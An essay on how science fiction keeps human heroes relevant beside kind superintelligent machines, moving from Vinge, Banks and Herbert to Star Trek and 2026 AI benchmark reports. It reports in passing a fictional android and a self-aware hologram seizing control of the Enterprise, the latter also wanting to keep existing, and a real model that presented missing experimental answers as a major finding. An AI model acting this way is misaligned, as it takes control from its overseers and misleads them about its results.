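# How fiction about benevolent superintelligence keeps humans relevant

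## Why a helpful superintelligence leaves human heroes with little to do

Science fiction has many machines that are far cleverer than any person, and a fair number of them are kind. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, they run a civilisation for the good of its people. In the film *Her*, one falls in love with a lonely man. These kind machines make plotting difficult because a story usually follows a person whose decisions determine the outcome, and a much more able machine that wants the same happy result would normally achieve it first. Writers have found several ways around this problem.

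In *Anatomy of the Action Picture* (2007), the film scholar David Bordwell goes through *Mission: Impossible III* almost scene by scene. Musgrave, a colleague of the secret agent Ethan Hunt, asks him to leave his desk job to rescue a young agent he trained, whom the arms dealer Owen Davian is holding in Berlin. Hunt's team gets her out, but an explosive capsule in her head kills her before Hunt can disable it. Hunt captures Davian, but gunmen free him. Davian then kidnaps Hunt's new wife, Julia, and gives Hunt 48 hours to hand over a mysterious object, the Rabbit's Foot, which Hunt has to steal from a skyscraper in Shanghai. The evidence suggests that Hunt's boss is secretly working for Davian, but the traitor is Musgrave. By the end Hunt has a capsule in his own skull and perhaps four minutes to live, and Julia, a doctor, must stop his heart and restart it.

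Suppose Hunt's world also had a machine that was far better than any person at searching, planning, reading people and practising medicine. It cares what happens to everyone in the film, and nothing stops it from acting.

The young agent disappears before the party starts. The machine either traces her to the factory within minutes or predicts the abduction and warns her not to go. Either way, Musgrave has no reason to telephone Hunt, who stays at the party. Suppose, though, that the machine misses all this and notices her only when she is in the helicopter with the capsule in her head. Hunt's team fails because it has to improvise a cure against the clock, but the machine already knows the cure. The agent has also posted Hunt a microdot, a message shrunk to the size of a full stop, naming the person she thinks is the traitor. Hunt's technician needs about half an hour of screen time to decipher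 it, and the name is wrong. The machine reads it at once and checks it against Musgrave's telephone calls. With Musgrave and Davian under arrest, no gunmen attack the convoy, nobody kidnaps Julia, and the 48 hours never begin. Hunt never has to make the choice between his wife and his agency that shows the audience what sort of man he is.

For all this, the machine only has to be much better than Hunt, not all-knowing, and speed alone would help a great deal. In *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers but is no cleverer, and called this "weak superhumanity". At that speed, a machine would have nearly 5,500 years of thinking time in Davian's 48 hours and more than seven years in Hunt's last four minutes, though it would still have to wait for the helicopter. Vinge thought "strong superhumanity" would involve more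 than speed, and doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would ever reach a human insight. Giving Davian a superintelligence too would bring back the suspense but wouldn't help Hunt much, because the contest would be between the two machines while he watched.

### The redundancy argument

A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. In 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A *benevolent* AI is one that wants what is good for people and acts on it. Engineers tend to say "aligned", meaning that the AI has the goals its makers intended. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, whom Lloyd quotes, explains the older term "friendly" in much the same way, as meaning that the machine's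 goals line up with human ones. A machine that means well may still be mistaken about what people need, so a careful statement of the problem has to specify both that the AI means well and that it does good.

The film example rests on seven premises:

1. A superintelligence exists in the story's world.
2. It far exceeds humans at whatever the plot requires.
3. It is willing to act.
4. It is still there.
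5. It can act without human help.
6. Its reach covers the place where the story happens.
7. Its help is good for people.

If all seven hold, no human choice decides the outcome, meaning that the outcome would be the same whatever the person chose. We call this the *redundancy argument*. If the machine is present, able and willing, the young agent lives whether Hunt storms the factory or stays at home. And because the machine's help does people good, Hunt has no reason to oppose it.

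The conclusion applies only to outcomes that a cleverer agent could bring about in Hunt's place, such as a rescue or an arrest, and not to whom he marries. Bordwell notes that most Hollywood films have two lines of action, commonly one about work and one about love. In *Mission: Impossible III*, the machine would remove the work plot and weaken the love plot, since Hunt would no longer have secret missions to lie to Julia about. The conclusion also doesn't apply to the people who built the machine. Their choices may have decided a great deal, but they made them before the story opened.

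Human redundancy is a problem for writers because stories, by convention, mostly need a decisive human. The film textbook chapter *Narrative* gives the formula as one protagonist, one goal and many obstacles. *The Problem with Realism and Naturalism in Cinema* describes classic Hollywood as insisting that individual characters cause what happens. For Bordwell, the first norm of Hollywood storytelling is that the characters' efforts to reach their goals drive the story, and another is the deadline. A superintelligence undermines both, because the efforts become pointless and the deadline is no longer a threat. But Bordwell describes a norm as a loosely bounded set of options, not an iron law. There are good stories in which the protagonist decides little, though they are a minority and hardly ever action films.

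Aristotle objected to gods who arrive at the end of a play to resolve everything. In the passage of the *Poetics* that appears in Sententiae Antiquae's *Against the Deus ex Machina*, he asks that the resolution come from the plot itself and not from "some divine contrivance", as happens in Euripides' *Medea*. A benevolent superintelligence creates a slightly different problem. A writer can introduce the machine and explain its powers at the start, so that its solution does come from the plot, but if it then solves everything immediately, there is no story left to tell. Aristotle did allow the gods a place outside the drama, in events before it begins or after it ends, and many science-fiction writers have put their machines somewhere similar.

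The argument that a helpful superintelligence leaves human heroes with little to do needs all seven of its premises, so a writer can bring the hero back by denying any one of them. The usual devices work this way. The laws of nature may prevent a superintelligence from existing where the story takes place, or the machine may be clever only up to a point. It may be able to help but refuse on principle, or it may help for a while and then leave. Some stories give a reason why it needs a human agent, and others send the hero beyond its reach. In others, the machine helps completely and permanently, but the help is a catastrophe that the hero can fight.

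Banks's Culture comes closer than most invented worlds to satisfying all seven on an ordinary day. It is a civilisation of some thirty trillion people, spread thinly through the galaxy, and Banks describes it in *A few notes on The Culture* as free of want, money and laws. Its superintelligent AIs, the *Minds*, run the starships and many of the enormous artificial habitats where most people live. Lesser AIs, the drones, are about as intelligent as humans. The ships need neither humans nor drones as crew, and Banks gives both a status on board "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". In a 2011 interview, *In conversation with David Conyers*, he said that a human captain giving orders to a ship's AI would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about. The Culture deals with other civilisations through a section named *Contact*, which studies them and sometimes interferes with them,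 and which includes a secret service, *Special Circumstances*. Both help keep the Culture's citizens safe, and Contact's good works also let citizens feel useful at second hand. Banks writes that people hate to feel useless, and that without this those who have everything would find life a little empty. Whether that is enough is disputed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, thinks people ought to be the main characters of their own future.

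### Writing a mind cleverer than one's own

A second difficulty, often confused with redundancy, is that writers cannot work out in detail what a character much cleverer than they are would say or do. Vinge met this problem early. According to *a tribute to vernor vinge* (2024), he was still in high school in 1962 when he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence is boosted by a link to a computer. It appeared four years later in *Analog*, edited by John W. Campbell. The important sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he once tried a similar story. Campbell's rejection letter opened with an apology and told Vinge that he couldn't write this story and "neither can anyone else".

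Vinge told the anecdote in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, and Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reprints his account. He concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage or, failing that, write about them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell himself had done. He added that a writer could also wait until the superman was senile, an option he had seen only in a television comedy. An earlier example of a child superman is the prodigy in J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which readers generally count as the first novel about superhuman intelligence. Chiang discusses the novel in an essay that (Roughly) Daily's *I've been discovering, much to my dismay* quotes at length.

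Yudkowsky turned the moral into a rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, which Arbital calls Vinge's Law. He also listed ways to cheat. An author can plant the means of a solution chapters before the character seems to find it on the spot, set only puzzles the character can solve, or decree that a brilliant-sounding plan works when such plans often fail in real life. Larry Niven added that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This makes a fast mind easier to fake than a deep one, so a patient novelist can portray Vinge's weak superhumanity but not the strong kind.

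James Wallace Harris, writing on the blog Classics of Science Fiction in 2025, calls Campbell's verdict silly. Campbell had filled his magazine with space travel decades before NASA existed, and with atomic bombs before 1945. Harris argues that if writers could describe those without having experienced them, they should be able to describe a superior mind too. He points out that Campbell had even published A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, whose heroes are superhuman, and that Daniel Keyes made the janitor in *Flowers for Algernon* a convincing genius.

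This is a fair reply to "neither can anyone else", but it is weaker against Vinge's Law. A writer can describe a rocket without being able to do what a rocket does, but someone has to think of a brilliant plan before a writer can put it on the page. The examples Harris finds believable are also modest ones, people with better memories or less need of sleep, and he says a writer only has to imagine slight enhancements. He finds the godlike beings of Arthur C. Clarke's novels fun but almost impossible to imagine. So Campbell was probably wrong about the story he turned down, which was about an amplified human, and closer to right about anything on the scale of a Mind.

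Human heroes would still be redundant even if Harris were right about everything. Arbital points out that we can predict that a cleverer agent will succeed without being able to predict what it will do. Anyone who could foresee every move by Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, could have played those moves without it, but people who couldn't foresee them could still have bet on it to win. A superintelligence is hard to write because the author has to invent its moves, but it makes the hero redundant simply by succeeding. An author who never shows the machine thinking, and reports only that the capsule in the young agent's head has gone dead, avoids Campbell's problem without solving Hunt's. Hostile superintelligences also show that the two problems are separate, since they are just as hard to write as kind ones but give people plenty to do.

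Vinge's 1993 essay raises both problems, though it is famous for the writer's problem. He expected people to create minds greater than their own within about thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Those minds would then design better ones. After that point, which he named the Singularity, the old ways of predicting the future would fail. Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers had felt the effect first, especially "hard" ones, who try to extrapolate from real science. They kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to the time after superhuman intelligence, and now even empires of a few planets did. *Foundation* and *Dune* had put recognisable people thousands of years ahead, but by the time of Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with Vinge, many of the field's leading writers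 would not speculate more than twenty years ahead.

The opaque wall limits what a writer can know, but Vinge also wrote of "the passing of humankind from center stage", which concerns what people would have left to do. This holds even in the kindest future he could imagine. His first hope was that humans would become their own successors. There would then be heroes again, but present-day readers couldn't follow them. For people who stayed as they are, he hoped for good treatment and perhaps "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", though with only the appearance of mastery they would decide nothing.

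In practice one device can deal with both problems, which may be why writers seldom distinguish them. Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that readers of hard science fiction can often see the author delaying the arrival of superhuman minds, keeping them offstage or limiting them "so you can still have a story about human-size characters". Vinge himself used two such devices. One was a disaster that set technology back to a level he could describe. The other was the "Zones" of his space operas, regions of the galaxy that differ in how far technology, and with it intelligence, can advance.

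## Story worlds where superintelligence cannot exist

The most direct way to keep a human hero relevant is to set the story in a world where superintelligence cannot exist. In the 2003 revision of his 1993 essay, Vinge added that space adventures could now be sorted by how their authors handle superhuman machines. He admitted that writers have "a bag of tricks for denying their possibility" or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot. Some of these tricks deny the redundancy argument's first premise, that a superintelligence exists. In these stories, the laws of nature make superintelligence impossible, people ban it, or technology collapses or stalls before anyone builds it.

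Vinge needed such a trick because, as he told Blaschke, he liked both Olaf Stapledon's sweeping histories and hard science fiction, and hard science fiction no longer left him any human empires to write about. Earlier, in a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni* quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he had written that for a story set more than a century ahead "one needs a nuclear war in between". The Zones gave him finer control, and he described them to Blaschke as "a very tunable restriction on progress".

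### The Zones of Thought

According to *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017), the idea first appeared in print in 1988, in Vinge's novelette "The Blabber". Vinge developed it fully in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where the galaxy has four concentric regions. In the Unthinking Depths around the core, even human-level thought is impossible. Next is the Slow Zone, which contains Earth. People think normally there, but nothing travels faster than light and no machine becomes as intelligent as a person. Farther out, in the Beyond, ships can travel faster than light, antigravity works and machines can be conscious. The outermost region is the Transcend, home of the Powers, minds so far above ours that the scholars who study them call their subject applied theology.

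Critics disagree about how intelligent the Beyond's machines can get. Jo Walton's *A Finite Future* (2011) puts them at human level, while SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* says they can be superhuman. There is some room for both readings because machines work better higher in the Beyond. Headbands that join a mind to a computer, for example, work well near the top and poorly in the middle. Vinge can therefore adjust how much help his characters get from their machines by changing how far the characters are from the core.

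A Power also cannot simply enter the Slow Zone to help. Vinge told the libertarian journal Prometheus (1999) that a superhuman being who did so would die, suspend operations or become dumber. The effect on ordinary ships is milder. A ship that strays over the boundary loses its faster-than-light drive, so crews who work nearby carry slower engines and coldsleep berths in case they have to travel out without it.

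The plot of *A Fire Upon the Deep* therefore moves down from the Transcend, where superintelligence can exist, towards regions where it cannot. A character quoted in *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* compares everyone below the Transcend to creatures swimming in an ocean abyss. Human researchers in the Transcend open an archive billions of years old and wake a malevolent Power, the Blight, which absorbs whole civilisations and controls their people. One ship escapes with a possible antidote to the bottom of the Beyond, where it crash-lands among the Tines, doglike aliens who each consist of a small pack sharing one mind. The Tines kill the adults, and two rival factions each get hold of a child. A second ship, carrying a librarian named Ravna, a man named Pham Nuwen and two alien traders, races to reach the antidote before the Blight does. Because the Powers can barely reach the Tines' medieval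 planet, it matters which faction a child trusts and whether a few tired travellers arrive in time.

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place some 30,000 years earlier, entirely inside the Slow Zone. Two fleets, one of traders called the Qeng Ho and one from an authoritarian society called the Emergents, reach a star whose one inhabited planet belongs to spiderlike aliens. The fleets cripple each other and have to wait in orbit until the Spiders' industry can help repair them. Walton notes that these people will never have AI, machine translation or uploaded minds. The Emergents' substitute is Focus, a form of mental slavery that turns a person into an obsessive specialist. The Focused do much of the work a reader would expect of an AI, including translating the Spiders' speech. The Spiders mistake them for AIs in revolt.

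Pham Nuwen, shown here earlier in his life, dreams of uniting human space, and Focus could hold such an empire together. He gives up the dream because he will not accept the slavery that Focus requires. A benevolent superintelligence could have run the empire without slaves, so he would not have had to choose.

The Zones would need suspiciously fine tuning to work as physics. A human brain is ordinary matter and works perfectly well in the Slow Zone, yet a machine that did the same things slightly better would have to fail there. A machine that did them a thousand times faster would also have to fail, or the Zone would allow what Vinge calls "weak superhumanity". A barrier that admits every human genius and nothing smarter looks like a plot convenience. The critic John Clute (2020), introducing a reissue of the novel, names a precursor that avoids this problem. In Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave*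 (1954), Earth has been passing through a region of space that hampers electrical and chemical processes, and everyone becomes more intelligent when Earth leaves it. Anderson's region slows brains down but doesn't impose a limit just above human intelligence.

Walton assumes that superhuman minds divided up the galaxy, for reasons the characters can only guess at. That would explain the tuning of the barriers, since engineers can put them wherever they like. It would also mean that a superintelligence exists and has decided to leave the inner galaxy to lesser minds, so the heroes owe their importance to that decision. If the Zones are natural, the first premise is false, at least locally, but if they are artificial, they belong with the stories in which a powerful being chooses not to interfere.

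Whether or not the barrier is natural, it can last for thousands of years because nobody below has to enforce it and no amount of ingenuity can weaken it. But the boundary can move, and objects can cross it. At the climax of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Pham uses the antidote to push the Slow Zone outward over the Tines' planet and the Blight's pursuing fleet. According to Stack Exchange, the planet is inside the Slow Zone by the time of the sequel. The Spiders also find an antigravity material that seems to have come from the Beyond.

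Pham himself is a more awkward exception. As Clute points out, he is a fragment of a Power in a patched-up human mind, and a mortally wounded Power sent his ship on its mission. So when he stops the Blight, he is partly carrying out a superintelligence's plan, and a strict reader may doubt that he escapes the redundancy argument. The Pham of *A Deepness in the Sky* escapes it more convincingly because he has only his own wits.

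### Bans on thinking machines

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place about ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, a crusade that destroyed thinking machines and left behind a religious commandment against building more. Samuel Butler had imagined something similar in *Erewhon* (1872), whose people wrecked most of their machinery long before the story begins. In Herbert's empire, trained people take the place of thinking machines, and they remain indispensable because no machine competes with them. Mentats do the calculating, and navigators of the Spacing Guild use a drug, melange, to foresee safe routes between the stars. The Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood, breed and train people for unusual mental powers.

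Vinge thought bans of this kind must fail because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. In his view, a government that forbids an advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He told Reason that governments would have a very hard time blocking the Singularity, except by blowing up the world.

Rough arithmetic supports him. Suppose a thousand worlds observe the ban, and each year there is a one in a million chance on each world that somebody builds a forbidden machine and gets away with it. Over ten thousand years, the expected number of breaches is ten, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. For an even chance of no breaches in that time, the yearly risk on each world would have to fall to about one in fourteen million. The calculation treats the worlds as independent and assumes that a single breach is enough to end the ban,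 which follows if the machine gives its owners a decisive lead.

Herbert's setting considerably lowers the risk that someone will break its taboo on thinking machines. The taboo is religious, so people police themselves and one another, and the Guild's monopoly on travel would leave a rogue world stranded. Mentats and navigators are also skilled enough that a ruler gains less by breaking it. Even so, the planet Ix's economy depends on devices that are barely legal, and in the later novels its navigation machines break the Guild's monopoly.

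A larger weakness of the ban is that it covers only machines. Vinge's essay lists four routes to superhuman intelligence, and one of them is improving the human mind biologically. The Bene Gesserit have spent centuries breeding for a man with superhuman foresight, and he arrives a generation early as Paul Atreides, the hero of the first book. Paul's son then rules for some 3,500 years and foresees most of what his subjects might do. The ban therefore keeps people at the centre of the plot only until one of them develops a superhuman mind.

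In Vinge's *The Peace War* (1984), a world government suppresses advanced research. The ban lasts about fifty years before underground hobbyists surpass the government's engineers, and in the sequel humanity has vanished from the Earth.

A ban also needs a motive. In Herbert's books, the complaint was partly against people who used machines to enslave other people. In the prequels by his son Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, the machines are the tyrants. Either grievance could plausibly start a crusade, but a ban on machines known to be kind would be much harder to keep. Every generation would have sick children whom a forbidden machine could cure, and their parents would have no reason to hate it. Stories with a ban therefore tend to imply that the machines, or their owners, deserved it, a claim about AI that stories set in the Zones don't have to make.

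### Collapse and levelling off

Writers can also explain the absence of superintelligence with a collapse of civilisation, but civilisations recover. Vinge told Prometheus that humanity could come back from a crash quite fast if it survived at all. One collapse therefore explains a few centuries at most, and a ten-thousand-year history needs repeated collapses, each in time to stop the next superintelligence.

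In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a talk on futures without superhuman minds, Vinge called this pattern of collapse and rebuilding the Wheel of Time. The Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, reports that he thought it the most probable of the futures he described there. Its lasting heroes would be archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools. Their success also weakens the pattern, because each civilisation that inherits the last one's work has a head start. Space settlement weakens it further. Vinge hoped that hundreds or thousands of separate human histories might one day exchange their experience by radio. Collapse would then have to strike every one of them before it built a superintelligence, just as a ban would have to hold in all of them.

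*A Deepness in the Sky* shows how even a sensible society might fall. The people of Namqem are educated, understand their own history and face no invasion or natural disaster. They keep making their economy more efficient until it has no slack left, while interest groups slowly make its rules more rigid. Small breakdowns then spread. Pham arrives with outside help and may save billions of lives. Vinge told Prometheus that a perfect rescue would only have put Namqem back on course for the same disaster. He also said the episode was partly a narrative tool.

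In a levelling-off, machines stop getting much cleverer, but nothing collapses. Vinge thought the most likely cause was a failure to master software. In the scenario from his 2007 talk, ambitious software projects fail more and more spectacularly, so nobody can make use of faster chips. Demand for them drops, and manufacturers slow down. Research into new materials then stagnates because it needs better computers, and hardware progress ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Vinge had already proposed, half-seriously, that software in such a world improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. If chips a thousand times faster bring one unit of improvement, chips a million times faster bring two.

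A story world can go without superintelligence for thousands of years only if the failure to build it is permanent, and most of the obstacles Vinge considered look temporary. A minority at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute so much that the machines of the day might fall short of a brain by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap would take about 33 doublings, or fifty to sixty-six years at the Moore's law rate of one doubling every eighteen months to two years, if that rate held. Vinge advised watching two trends, large software projects and the use of biological models in massively parallel systems. Today's AI grew out of the second, so failure to work out the software is a less plausible explanation in a new novel than it was in 1999. Vinge did not expect the plateau to last for ever. Looking 20,000 or 50,000 years ahead, he thought it reasonable that the species would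 at some point become something greater.

### A far future that looks human by default

Making superintelligence physically impossible is the most openly contrived way to keep people in charge of a plot. A story in which a kind machine refuses to help, or leaves, suggests something about how kind machines behave. Vinge makes no such claim with the Zones, and he never presented them as a forecast. He called them a gimmick when he spoke to Blaschke, and said that a realistic interstellar civilisation without superhuman minds takes "some almost fantastical assumptions".

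Readers can miss the assumption that superintelligence cannot exist and still accept the future built on it. Ten thousand years of dukes and merchants look like the natural course of events, especially when the explanation is in another book. Walton observes that to the characters of *A Deepness in the Sky*, the Slow Zone is the universe, and Vinge acknowledged that anyone who hasn't read *A Fire Upon the Deep* is in the same position. Readers who have will catch the irony, noted by the SF Encyclopedia, that the whole story takes place close to the border of the Beyond and the travellers set off in the wrong direction at the end.

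Vinge's characters call AI and the other things they cannot have the "Failed Dreams". He said the phrase also refers to our own time, whose hopes may look like failed dreams in seventy years. His most detailed human future is one where those hopes failed, but he did not think it the most likely. In 2007, while describing futures without a Singularity, he said he still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

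Vinge was more scrupulous than many of his colleagues about explaining why superintelligence is absent from a story. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventures had post-human or transhuman beings somewhere in the background, and said that many hard science-fiction writers felt obliged to address the Singularity, if only to explain its absence. Writers who feel no such obligation give their starships human captains simply by convention.

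## Robots and ship computers that are clever only up to a point

Most of those human captains have a talking machine on board. It answers questions, calculates courses and may have a personality, but it never becomes good enough to take the captain's job. In these stories, the redundancy argument's second premise, that a superintelligence far exceeds humans at whatever the plot requires, is false.

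A *capability ceiling* is a limit on what a fictional AI can do. Some writers give the ceiling a cause. Vinge does this with the Slow Zone, so readers can work out where the limit applies and what would remove it, and he has to respect it for the rest of the book. Other writers leave the ceiling unexplained. The machine just can't do whatever the hero is there to do, and the writer can move the limit whenever the plot requires it.

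The unexplained limits on these AIs take three forms. Sometimes the AI can't do a task at all. Sometimes it can, but it never starts without an order. And sometimes it does something extraordinary once, and the writers then forget that it can. *Her* is a mild example of the third, since anyone can buy a superhuman assistant but the economy carries on as before.

An AI that waits for orders, such as a ship's computer, differs from the powerful beings who choose not to interfere. Those beings have noticed the problem and decided on principle to leave it alone. The computer is willing to help and obeys at once when asked, but it lacks a large part of intelligence, which is noticing that something needs doing.

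### Star Wars and Interstellar

George Lucas's *Star Wars* (1977) has two robots, or droids, among its main characters. C-3PO is an anxious interpreter who knows more than six million forms of communication. R2-D2 is a small, stubborn mechanic who repairs spacecraft in flight and breaks into enemy computers. Each is far better than any person at his own job, though neither is a superintelligence. R2-D2 also acts on his own initiative when he slips away from his new owner, the young farmer Luke Skywalker, to deliver a message. Luke gets into the story by going after him.

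In *Star Wars*, the machines' abilities reach their limit in combat. When four enemy fighters chase the *Millennium Falcon*, Luke and the ship's pilot, Han Solo, climb into gun turrets and aim by hand. Yet the ship's computer can plot a jump past light speed without hitting a star, which looks at least as hard as hitting a fighter. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which automatically tracks and shoots at incoming missiles, went into service about three years after the film came out. Nobody on the *Falcon* explains why its guns can't do the same, and few viewers will have wondered, because the scene is more exciting with people in the turrets.

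C-3PO's limits change with the plot. He tells Luke that he is no good at telling stories, but two films later, in *Return of the Jedi* (1983), he tells a village of forest creatures about the war so well that they join it.

At the climax of the first film, Lucas does give a reason for relying on a person. One pilot attacks the Death Star, a battle station that can destroy planets, with his targeting computer on, and misses. Luke switches his off and hits the target by trusting the Force, a mystical power that some living things can feel and droids apparently can't. The films consistently treat the Force as a rule of their universe, so it explains Luke's advantage over a machine in that scene, but they don't explain why he is needed in the gun turret.

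Christopher Nolan's *Interstellar* (2014) also offers an explanation, though from an unreliable character. TARS and CASE are dry-humoured military robots who accompany a few astronauts in search of a new home for humanity. An astronaut named Mann says that machines improvise badly because nobody can program a fear of death into them. Events soon seem to prove him right. Mann wrecks part of the mother ship and sets it spinning, and the pilot, Cooper, manages to dock with it even though CASE tells him it isn't possible.

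The details fit Mann's theory less well. Cooper tells CASE to take the controls if he blacks out, so the robot can evidently fly the manoeuvre, and without the risk of blacking out. TARS has also already improvised. Mann tried to murder Cooper, and TARS, without an order, disabled the automatic docking system because he trusted Mann less than the humans did. Later, inside a black hole, TARS collects the data that will save humanity, and Cooper sends it to his daughter by making the second hand of her watch tick in Morse code. Cooper thinks love allowed him to find her, but even if he is right, TARS could have sent the Morse code.

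### The Enterprise's computer

*Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which ran from 1987 to 1994, follows the crew of the starship *Enterprise*. The ship's computer answers spoken questions on almost any subject, runs the life support and fills the holodeck, a room that simulates places and people. Yet to fly the ship, Captain Jean-Luc Picard tells an officer where to go, the officer taps the order into a console, and the computer does the rest. The Prime Directive forbids the crew from meddling with less developed civilisations, but it doesn't explain why the computer's role is limited aboard the ship.

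The *Enterprise*'s computer seldom reports anything unless asked. In "Schisms" (1992), aliens abduct members of the crew, and the computer mentions that two are missing only when Picard asks. Yet the ship can run without people when the plot requires it. In "Brothers" (1990), Data, an android who serves as an officer, answers a signal from the man who built him. He imitates Picard's voice, locks everyone else out of the controls and flies the ship to another planet with no human help. Afterward, about a thousand people go back to running the ship.

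In "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), the chief engineer, Geordi La Forge, takes Data to the holodeck, where La Forge plays Watson and Data plays Sherlock Holmes. Data has memorised every Holmes story, so he names the culprit at once and spoils the game. The ship's doctor, Katherine Pulaski, says that he can only look up answers and could never solve a mystery that was new to him. La Forge asks the computer for a new case. The computer assembles one from pieces of the old ones, Data recognises the pieces, and Pulaski is unimpressed. La Forge then asks for a mystery with an opponent able to defeat Data, when he should have said Holmes.

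A villain who can defeat Data has to out-think a real android rather than a detective in a story, so the computer meets the request by making Holmes's enemy, Professor Moriarty, self-aware. Moriarty overhears La Forge speaking to the computer and learns to command it himself. He draws a picture of the *Enterprise*, which he has never seen, kidnaps Pulaski and gains enough control of the ship to make it shudder. Picard enters the holodeck to talk to him and finds that Moriarty is no longer a villain and mainly wants to go on existing. Moriarty gives back control of the ship, and Picard has his program stored and promises that the crew will look for a way to let him live outside the holodeck.

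One sentence from an engineer is enough for the computer to create a mind that can rival the cleverest officer on board. A computer that can do this has no obvious need of a captain, but the crew treat the incident as a fault in recreational equipment. When the Borg, a collective of part-machine beings, come to conquer Earth in a 1990 story, nobody asks the holodeck for an opponent who can defeat them.

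The writers didn't entirely forget what the computer could do. In "Booby Trap" (1989), La Forge has the holodeck simulate one of the ship's designers, and together they work out how to escape from an ancient trap. He considers letting the computer steer, but Picard flies the ship out by hand with nearly all its power off. Moriarty returns in "Ship in a Bottle" (1993), and Picard's crew defeat him by tricking him into living inside a simulation. Even then, the writers didn't ask what else the computer that created him could do.

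The first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas*, came out the year *The Next Generation* began, and Banks had already rejected this kind of ship. His remark about the captain and the flea rested on timing. He told Conyers that when he was putting the Culture together in the 1970s, it seemed clear that strong AI would arrive before true interstellar travel and would keep improving. If so, any civilisation that can build a starship can also build something much better than a human captain. The Culture's humans don't try to compete with its machines. They once tried every kind of upgrade, found that purpose-built machines would always do better, and mostly went back to being recognisably human. Banks saw this as a way of future-proofing the stories.

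In *Star Trek*, humans develop faster-than-light travel before superintelligence, and the ship's computer still waits for instructions in the twenty-fourth century. That order is possible, but the series doesn't explain why AI research stopped for three hundred years while physics continued.

### The waiting computer and the AI of 2026

History has so far followed Banks's order. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests them on tasks, largely in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers,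 and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow roughly tenfold in a year, whereas the *Enterprise*'s computer doesn't noticeably improve in seven years.

Even people who follow the trend professionally have underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, withdrew the forecast as much too conservative because a new model had already reached about twelve hours. The measurement is rough, and the plausible range for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how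 long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's tests show that one instruction can now set off more than a working day's labour. A person still assigns each task, so the tests don't show that today's AI acts unasked. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes telling Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and settled on a newsletter for equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments. It started to schedule its own future work and asked whether it could begin requesting public records. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, stopped it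 there and asked for a demonstration instead.

This makes the *Enterprise*'s passivity hard to explain, since a standing order would fix it. Picard could tell the computer once to report any crew member who vanishes, or to watch for threats and suggest responses, and it would never need initiative of its own. Fable's request for permission also suggests that a captain might still approve plans on a ship run by a capable AI, which is a real job but involves much less work at the consoles.

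### Uneven abilities

The best defence of the capability ceiling is that real AI is also brilliant at some things and poor at others. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on a combined index of mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at programming. The gaps are wider in ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own jobs and graded them as it would grade its staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie for first on Epoch's general index of capabilities, but Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Fable.

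Some of the failures would make good scenes in fiction. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read, even though it had seen many examples of Epoch's clean house style.

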